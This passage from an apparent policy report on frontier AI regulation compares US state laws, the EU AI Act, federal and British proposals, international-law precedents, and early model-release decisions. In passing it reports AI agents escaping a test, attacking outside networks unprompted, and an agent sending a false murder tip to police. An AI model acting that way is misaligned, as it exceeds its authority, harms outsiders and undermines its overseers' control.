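New York's law is similar to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns and runs them, renew it at least every two years, and share the cost of the office that supervises them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the duties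 may grow.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies may sign it or show in some other way that they meet these duties. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property.

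| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models, internal use and incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Similar, with faster incident reports, an ownership statement and fees | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
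| AI Act (EU) | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate other models | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is €600 million, far more than a $1 million fine. But the American laws cover the period before release more fully. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover OpenAI's escaped prototype, which was never meant for release. California and New York both require large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

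None of the three laws imposes a general duty on developers to take reasonable care. California's SB 1047 would have done so, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. New York's original act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

The state laws also do little to support a duty to warn followers. Incident reports to California and New York are exempt from public-records laws. Officials may share them with other government bodies, but rivals will see only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A company could therefore repeat another's accident months after the state learned of it. The reports that developers publish with new models are more useful to rivals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these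 public reports with similar disclosures in the EU, which go directly to regulators.

### When a follower can rely on earlier work

SB 53 mostly rules out the argument that a follower's model adds little risk because a rival's model can already do the same things. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model" ("foundation model" is the law's term for a general-purpose model).

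Suppose a first mover's model and a follower's model both explain how to make a virus more contagious. If a textbook gives the same explanation, neither developer has to count it as a catastrophic risk. If the first mover's model is the only other source, the follower still has to count it. The case would be harder if someone posted the first model's answer on a public website, since the follower could argue that the website was a separate source. The exclusion covers only information, so a follower couldn't use it for a model that carries out cyberattacks by itself. New York's act has the same wording.

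The EU's Code is more lenient toward followers. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The developer can then skip two expensive steps for that risk: hiring independent evaluators before release and giving outside evaluators free access to the model afterward. The developer still has to do its own assessment.

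The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or its developer must have completed the full assessment, found the risk acceptable and reported to the EU's AI Office. The company relying on the reference model must also know enough about how it works, what it can do and what safeguards it has. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know this about its own models, but for someone else's model it needs all the relevant information, including the weights.

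Suppose company A completes the full assessment for a new model, with outside experts testing its hacking abilities, and publishes the weights. Nine months later, company B wants to release its own model. B runs good, up-to-date hacking benchmarks on both models. B's model scores 58% on one and 40% on another, compared with 61% and 44% for A's. B can't foresee any materially different way for its model to cause a cyberattack, and it knows of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would raise the risk. B may therefore release its model without having outside evaluators test its hacking abilities. If B's model knows more biology than A's, B still needs outside evaluators to assess the risk from biological weapons.

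Several changes to the example would remove the exemption:

- A offers its model only as an online service and keeps the details private. B can't see enough of it to make the comparison.
- B gives its model tools for working unsupervised on the open internet, which A's model lacked. The benchmark scores no longer settle the matter.
- An accident shows that A's model was not acceptably safe after all. B then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

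This exemption is the clearest case in the three laws of a heavier burden on the first mover. A company whose model scores materially higher than every available reference model can't use it, however small or poor the company is. But the company most likely to benefit from the first mover's assessment is the first mover itself, when it releases a cheaper or weaker version of the same model. Followers benefit mainly when the first mover publishes its weights, which leading companies usually don't do.

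Concentrating outside evaluators on new abilities makes sense because few people can do this work. The exemption is riskier when benchmarks fail to measure important risks. A score for hacking skill is weak evidence of whether an agent will attack outsiders without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If the tests fail to detect such a tendency in A's model, they will probably fail to detect it in B's.

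### What a fixed threshold catches and misses

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and the number needed for a given ability tends to fall over time. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to build the first model able to attack a power grid, and better methods then cut the requirement by two-thirds every year. After one year, a follower needs about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold in California and New York. After three years, it needs about 7.4 × 10²⁴, which is also below the European threshold. The follower might not have to report on its model, even though the first company had to report on one that was equally dangerous. The law is stricter with the first mover here, but only by accident, because the follower falls below the thresholds by training its model more efficiently, which doesn't make the model safer.

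A pioneer can escape in the same way. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, around the time of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that SB 1047 would have required to apply. Models of this kind also improve when they have longer to work on a question, and that computing doesn't count toward the threshold because it happens after training.

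As computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the frontier can afford to cross a computing threshold that once applied only to the leaders. The $500 million revenue test exempts many of them from the stricter rules, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers now train models partly on text generated by other models, and it is unclear whether the computing used to generate that text should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company that uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then trains a successor with far less computing. The successor might be more dangerous than the first model and still fall outside the law.

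By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still describe developers "at the frontier". It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Thresholds based on computing and revenue meet both criteria fairly well, while a test of who was first would meet neither. The Legislature would have to make any change to the law.

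A law could name the dangerous abilities directly. The Senate proposal described below would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and the EU's definition of systemic risk likewise covers abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A moving standard keeps up with progress, but it may exempt a developer that reaches last year's dangerous ability after the leaders have moved on. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. Negligence law creates a similar incentive.

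### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. When they wrote, they counted five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

They compare AI companies to banks. A drug stays much the same once it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A safe financial product can become dangerous overnight because the bank selling it made a mistake elsewhere. An AI company can likewise lose a secret training method to a spy, hire a saboteur, or combine two models that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Rules about individual models would miss these dangers. They might also treat hundreds of small models working together as less dangerous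 than a single large one. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, suggests this would be a mistake.

The spending test has an advantage for dealing with first movers because it can bring a company under supervision before it trains the model that turns out to be the first of its kind. The list of companies that spend billions also changes less from year to year than the list of leading models does.

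But a developer's spending is a better guide to its wealth than to the danger it poses. A technology company could spend $2 billion on models that trail the frontier and face the full set of duties, while a small laboratory with a better idea could reach a new capability for $200 million and face none. A follower can also avoid most of the first mover's research costs by copying a published method. Soon after OpenAI released o1, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek built models that reasoned in the same way. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

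Spending can also be hard to define. The sample text counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building broadly capable models, so companies would argue over which projects to include, and some might move work to partners. But accountants have long experience with disputes about research budgets.

SB 53 already combines the two approaches. A company comes under the law because of the compute used to train its model, but many of its duties concern how it runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the approaches can be combined and that rules about models still have a role. Adding a power like the European Commission's to designate a dangerous model regardless of its cost would cover a first mover that spent little, but only after the regulator learned of the model.

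### Federal proposals in the United States

Senate negotiations in September 2026 are the closest Congress has come to a general duty of care for AI developers. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The secretary of commerce might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

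A duty like this would apply to the first mover before anyone was hurt, which a negligence suit can't do. But reasonable steps would be hardest to define for a model unlike any before it, so much would depend on the commerce secretary's judgment and how far courts deferred to it. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. If it displaced parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the new rules could be weaker or stronger than the current ones, depending on how Congress wrote the duty.

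At the end of September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley announced a narrower bill about AI agents that hack. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to both. On October 1, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley had introduced the bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat.

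Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A company would have a good defense if its agents escaped without any warning, and a worse one if it had received an alert or had read about OpenAI's accident and changed nothing. The bill would therefore tend to be harder on followers than on first movers, unless the first mover had warnings of its own. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that criminal hacking laws can be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

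The White House had mostly relied on voluntary commitments, including an accord that companies signed in September. It went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The governments affected had learned of this only months afterward. The White House ordered Anthropic and other frontier companies to disclose any known incidents immediately and help repair the damage. Kahn called the order the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. It covers any known incident of this kind, whereas SB 53 leaves out many in which nobody was hurt.

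Democrats made further proposals that month. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House member circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks.

Neither the Senate's duty of care nor the Hawley–Murphy bill is known to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

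### Britain's proposed power to stop a model

Britain has respected experts in its AI Security Institute but no law on frontier AI safety. The institute tests models with companies' permission. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, identified ten gaps in this arrangement and recommended that the government close all of them.

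One gap is that ministers lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Another is that people harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold anyone liable and obtain compensation. The committee also supports measures including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, evidence of safety before release, and controls on internal use. It wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as the publication of weights. These would matter most for the first release of a new capability, when waiting can still keep it out of circulation.

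Liability rules would be of little use in a disaster that caused more damage than the company could pay for, whereas the power to stop a model could prevent such a disaster if the government used it in time. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledges, so Britain could keep a model off its own market more easily than it could stop a dangerous test in California.

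In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers can too freely pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The first mover would usually be responsible under this test because of its knowledge and control, so a follower with both would be equally responsible.

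The government has not committed to a bill. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote in September that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out new principles for AI safety when the business committee's chair questioned him (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up development. Faster development would give a regulator with the power to stop a model less time to decide whether to do so.

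## What leading states owe other states

Britain's ministers have no power over a dangerous AI test in California, so they depend on the American government to supervise it. Under international law, a government has duties when companies on its territory endanger people abroad. Judges and arbitrators developed these duties in cases about factory smoke, sea mines and deep-sea mining, but no international court has yet applied them to AI.

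### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulfur dioxide from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitration. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), the tribunal held that a state may not permit a use of its territory that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. It had already awarded the United States $78,000, and it now limited the smelter's emissions. Lawyers have since extended this "no-harm rule" well beyond fumes. But Canada had agreed by treaty to pay whatever the tribunal awarded, so the tribunal did not decide when a government is responsible for harm caused by a private company.

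*Corfu Channel* (1949) added a duty to warn. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) never established who laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. By the same reasoning, if a government learns that a laboratory's AI agents have entered foreign networks, it should tell the affected countries, even if it had no part in the test.

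The most detailed version of the rule is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles cover lawful activities that might cause significant harm across a border, including those with only a small chance of causing a disaster. The government responsible must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least reduce the risk. In practice, it has to:

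- require operators to get its permission first
- assess the possible harm abroad before giving permission
- notify the countries likely to be affected, and give them up to six months to respond before it decides
- consult them about precautions if they ask
- tell them about any emergency without delay.

A pioneering company could lose its lead during a six-month wait. The articles also let a government withhold information that is vital to national security or industrial secrets, which might cover most of what other countries would want to know about a frontier model. The articles are not a treaty, and while courts treat the basic duty to prevent harm as binding on all states, the status of the detailed steps is less certain.

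### How much effort a state owes

Under the due diligence standard, a state must use its best efforts to prevent activities under its control from harming other states. A state that takes all appropriate measures has met this duty even if an accident happens. The standard resembles reasonable care in negligence law, and it is just as hard to define for something nobody has done before.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, sponsored a company that wanted to explore the deep seabed for minerals, but feared it could not afford to pay for any damage. It raised the question of what sponsoring states are responsible for, which went to a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The chamber's opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), calls due diligence "a variable concept". Riskier activities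 require more of it, so a state must supervise mining more strictly than prospecting. Precautions once sufficient can also become inadequate as knowledge improves.

A government that hosts the first AI system of a kind could owe more supervision than usual because the risk may be high, but it also has less knowledge to act on. After an accident, the standard of care rises for every country. The United States could excuse weak supervision of hacking tests in June 2026 more easily than China or Britain could in 2027.

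Ignorance only partly excuses a state. According to the American Society of International Law, the chamber required precautions even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, if "there are plausible indications of potential risk". Published warnings from AI researchers would probably count as such indications.

Poisel emphasizes in *Deep Seabed Mining* that the chamber held all sponsoring states to the same high standard, whatever their wealth. The chamber reasoned that mining companies might otherwise set up in whichever country had the weakest rules. AI companies could do the same if follower states faced a lower standard, since renting servers in another country is far easier than moving a mining ship. Nauru did get some reassurance, because a state that supervises properly is not liable for what its contractor does, even if the contractor can't pay and the damage goes uncompensated.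 The chamber suggested that a trust fund might cover such damage.

The newest authority is the ICJ's unanimous advisory opinion of July 23, 2025, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, which describes the due diligence required of states in protecting the climate as "stringent". The duty includes regulating private companies, as Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* notes, so a government can breach it by failing to regulate them. States also owe the duty to the international community as a whole, according to the law firm summary *A landmark climate verdict*. A country could therefore complain of a breach without having suffered special damage.

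If the same principles governed AI, other countries could object to a lax American or Chinese government before any accident reached them. But the court relied on decades of climate science that governments had approved. Governments have nothing comparable on the dangers of AI, and a court might hesitate to call for stringent care against a risk whose size experts still dispute.

### Where the law is untested

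Suppose an American company tests agents on servers it rents in Ireland, and the agents escape and shut down a hospital's computers in Kenya. Kenya would face several difficulties in bringing a claim.

International law does not usually treat a company's conduct as its government's unless the government directed or controlled it. A due diligence claim avoids this obstacle because Kenya would be complaining about the American government's own failure to act. Kenya could argue that the United States lacked the system for authorizing dangerous tests that the commission's articles require. The United States could reply that no other government had one either. Ireland might also be responsible, since the articles apply both where an activity is planned and where it is carried out. If the company had published its model's weights and someone in a third country had run the agents, it would be even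 less clear which government should have prevented the harm.

Foreseeability is also a difficulty. Under the commission's commentary, it depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. A government may know much less than that about a new model, because it relies on what the developer tells it. If ignorance were a valid excuse, governments would have a reason not to ask. A state that hosts developers could remove the excuse by requiring them to report dangerous test results, which is probably the least it must do to meet its duty of due diligence.

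The kind of harm may matter most. The articles cover only harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences", a limit the commission chose to exclude matters such as monetary policy. They would probably cover the deaths of patients when the hospital's machines failed, but probably not data theft, which accounts for most of the known damage from escaped agents. States have also disagreed for years about whether due diligence applies to computer networks. In 2015, a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but only as a voluntary norm. Britain and Israel have since expressed doubt that a binding rule exists.

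### Who pays when a satellite falls

The 1972 Space Liability Convention sets a much stricter standard than due diligence. If a space object causes damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, the state that launched it is absolutely liable, however careful it was, and the convention sets no upper limit on compensation. For collisions in space, where both sides have chosen to accept the risk, a state pays only if it was at fault. These rules apply even if a private company built and owned the object.

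In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and cleanup. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, without admitting that the 1972 Liability Convention required it to.

The Space Liability Convention applies to every launching state, regardless of when it first reached orbit. But only a handful of countries could launch satellites when the convention opened for signature in 1972, so they were accepting a burden that would fall almost entirely on themselves. They could accept it because falling debris rarely hits anything valuable.

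Under a similar treaty for AI, Kenya would not have to prove a lack of diligence or hope that the company could pay. But the treaty would be harder to operate. Rocket launches are rare and visible, and wreckage usually shows where it came from, whereas a copied model can run anywhere and its victims may never learn who built it. The leading states would also risk paying far more than the Soviet Union paid Canada.

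### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Environmental treaties often require more of some countries than of others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries that used little of them ten extra years to comply. The Rio Declaration of 1992 called this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities". It said developed countries should do more because of the pressure they put on the environment and because of the technology and money they have. These two reasons are close to Shue's principles of cleaning up one's own mess and ability to pay.

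In a formal statement at Rio, the United States accepted that developed countries had a "special leadership role" but rejected any reading of the principle that implied legal obligations or liability. The principle has since gained legal weight. The ICJ held in its climate opinion, as ASIL reports, that the due diligence states owe under the Paris Agreement depends on their differentiated responsibilities and capabilities.

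Applied to AI, the principle would give the United States and China more to do than Kenya because of their money, expertise and companies. It would give two equally capable countries the same duties, whichever came first. The climate record also shows that a treaty's fixed groups of countries can go out of date. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for developed countries. China had no target, and in about 2006 it passed the United States as the largest annual emitter. An AI treaty that listed its leading states by name could go out of date much faster.

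### The privileges of great powers

*Special Responsibilities* (Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues, 2012), a book on international relations, examines why some states take on duties that others don't, using nuclear weapons, climate change and global finance as cases. States are equal in law but very unequal in power, and neither fact gives a workable way to divide responsibility for a global problem. So governments assign special responsibilities to the states best placed to act. According to the book, a powerful state can't give itself such a role, because the role depends on others accepting it.

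The difficulty is that special duties usually come with special rights. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council has primary responsibility for peace, and its five permanent members have a veto. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further and makes being first a legal status. It recognizes only states that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, which limits the category to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons while they pursue disarmament negotiations, but no other member may have them. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, all five still have nuclear weapons. India, which first tested in 1974, has refused to join and calls the treaty discriminatory.

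A leading AI state could make the same kind of bargain. If it has a special duty to keep dangerous models under control, it can cite that duty to justify deciding who else may build them. American limits on exports of advanced chips to China may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but they already protect an American lead as well. Other countries would have good reason to demand something in return if they let a leading state decide this, such as access to safety research or a say in the rules.

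### A pledge not to destroy satellites

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites, and she invited other countries to make the same commitment.

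Canada made the same pledge the next month, and eight more countries had joined by the end of 2022. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling on all states to make the pledge, with 155 votes in favor, 9 against and 9 abstentions. By late 2023, 37 countries had made it, including the United States and every member of the European Union.

Only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile: the United States, Russia, China and India. Russia and China voted against the resolution, India abstained, and none of the three joined the United States in giving up the tests. Few of the countries that did join had any plans to carry out such tests.

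The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. It had last shot down a satellite in 2008, with a type of ship-launched missile that it kept. The pledge doesn't restrict owning such weapons, testing them without hitting anything, or attacking satellites by other means. More than half of the world's working satellites were American in 2022, so the United States also had the most to gain from less debris. Russia and China objected that the pledge didn't limit the weapons, and preferred a treaty they had drafted on weapons in space.

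No country is known to have carried out a destructive test of this kind in the three years after the announcement. This is weak evidence that the announcement worked, because there were four such tests in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021, and at that rate three years would pass without one about 45% of the time.

Even a country that copies a pledge may not keep it. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. A country can't hide that it has shattered a satellite, because other countries track the debris by radar. Work in AI laboratories, like work in biological ones, is easier to hide. If a leading state announced that its companies would not train a certain kind of model, its rivals would have trouble checking, and the leading state would have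 trouble checking the same promise from them.

### What the United States and China have accepted

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and both governments published what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

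These written commitments are small. Neither passage defines an incident or obliges a government to report one. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that officials meeting in New York before the summit had discussed early warnings of potential threats. A promise to give such warnings would have come closer to the duty in *Corfu Channel*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reported that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. China had reason to want limits on a race in which American companies were ahead.

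The November commitments sounded stronger but rest mostly on remarks to the press. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, just after the United States had tightened its chip restrictions, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

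The public knows of this agreement through Bessent's remarks. In its own account of the summit, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that somebody switched the system on.

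An earlier agreement was narrower and firmer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. It wasn't a treaty either, but each government could at least cite the other's account.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva adopted a written decision on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus.

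New rules on AI weapons had broad support, and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on them on October 29, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat due to chair the CCW committee proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

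The UN arms conference gave an expert group two years to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons but put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear treaty mandate.

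As with the anti-satellite pledge, most of the support came from countries with less to give up. The United States had led on that pledge, which meant forgoing a test it no longer needed, but it was among the countries that resisted binding limits on weapons it was still developing. Because the convention works by consensus, either the United States or Russia can block a binding text again when the expert group finishes in 2028.

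## How early release decisions shaped what rivals did

The moral argument from influence assumes that rivals copy what the first mover does. An early decision becomes a precedent when others later copy or cite it. Four well-known decisions offer evidence on whether this happens: OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019, its launch of ChatGPT in 2022, its decision not to disclose how it trained GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

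It is hard to prove that one company copied another, because both may have been responding to the same danger or the same market. We also can't observe what rivals would have done if the 2019 decision had been different. The four famous cases are a biased sample, since people soon forget decisions that nobody followed. Timing and stated reasons still provide some evidence. Imitation can't be the whole explanation if a rival started before the first mover acted, but it is more likely if the rival named the first mover's decision as its model.

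### GPT-2 and staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. AI researchers usually published their models then, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed fake news, impersonation and automated spam among the likely misuses. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model but hoped to gain time for a discussion of what the field should publish.

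Academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May and only then began to speak of a "staged release". It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

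Some rivals copied the approach. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a similar model, GROVER, and at first withheld the larger versions. Hugging Face decided not to release its own large model. OpenAI wrote in August that both had explicitly adopted staged release. OpenAI was describing its own influence, but the timing fits, since both decisions came within four months of the announcement.

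Others tried to reproduce GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had succeeded. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, he reported that it scored 43.8 on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower is better, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2.

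In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students at Brown University built a copy of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and no previous experience of language modeling. The copy closely matched GPT-2 on most of their tests. They argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. They published the weights in August, so anyone could download a model of GPT-2's full size more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

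OpenAI's own assessment was cautiously favorable. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found people discussing misuse in online forums, but little sign of actual misuse. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion. They admitted that they had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got in replicating the model. They recommended that AI laboratories talk to one another before publishing.

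The lack of misuse doesn't prove that the delay worked, because the smaller versions and the Brown copy were freely available for part of that time and nobody seems to have done much harm with those either.

Jack Clark, who helped make OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 slowly and later co-founded Anthropic, has become more critical of that decision. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) suspects that the slow release provoked more copies than immediate publication would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He writes that the misuses OpenAI predicted did arrive, but mostly years later and with much better models. He estimates that by 2024 it cost about $250 to train a model like GPT-2.

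Clark's suspicion is plausible for the Brown students, who were openly challenging OpenAI's strategy. It is less plausible for companies that were building large language models anyway. Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, and a company with that much computing power probably had reason to train large models whether or not it objected to OpenAI's strategy.

Developers continued to stage releases after GPT-2, though not always successfully. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened.

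### ChatGPT and the unreleased Claude

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on November 30, 2022. It called the chatbot a research preview and said it wanted users' feedback on its strengths and weaknesses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had built an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic held it back for fear of starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive". Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, according to a blog entry by Willison (2026).

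If Amodei is right, Anthropic built a chatbot of this kind before OpenAI did, but OpenAI released one first. Google may have built one before either of them, since it had shown its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 without opening it to the public. Amodei was speaking more than three years later and had a commercial interest in his company's reputation for caution. Even on his account, Anthropic's restraint set no example at the time, because the public didn't know about it.

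*The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI and added to the pressure to launch one first. If so, the unreleased Claude may have hastened the race that Anthropic hoped to avoid. A company that delays a release in secret can still alarm its rivals, without giving them a reason to delay their own.

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. The company announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023 and began admitting users from a waiting list in March. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7. The chatbot soon sent some testers insults and threats, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

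The case that ChatGPT's release caused a rival to launch its own product is much stronger for Google than for Microsoft. Google had had the technology for at least a year and a half without offering it widely, then announced a product less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT had suddenly threatened its main business, search. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had been testing chatbots in Bing well before November 2022, so it would probably have launched a similar product anyway. ChatGPT's success may only have led it to launch sooner.

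The precedent made rivals less careful, at least for a time. Companies that had held back chatbots because they were unreliable now planned to fix the problems after launch. Google kept some of its caution and began with a waiting list and a smaller version of its model.

### GPT-4 and what companies disclose

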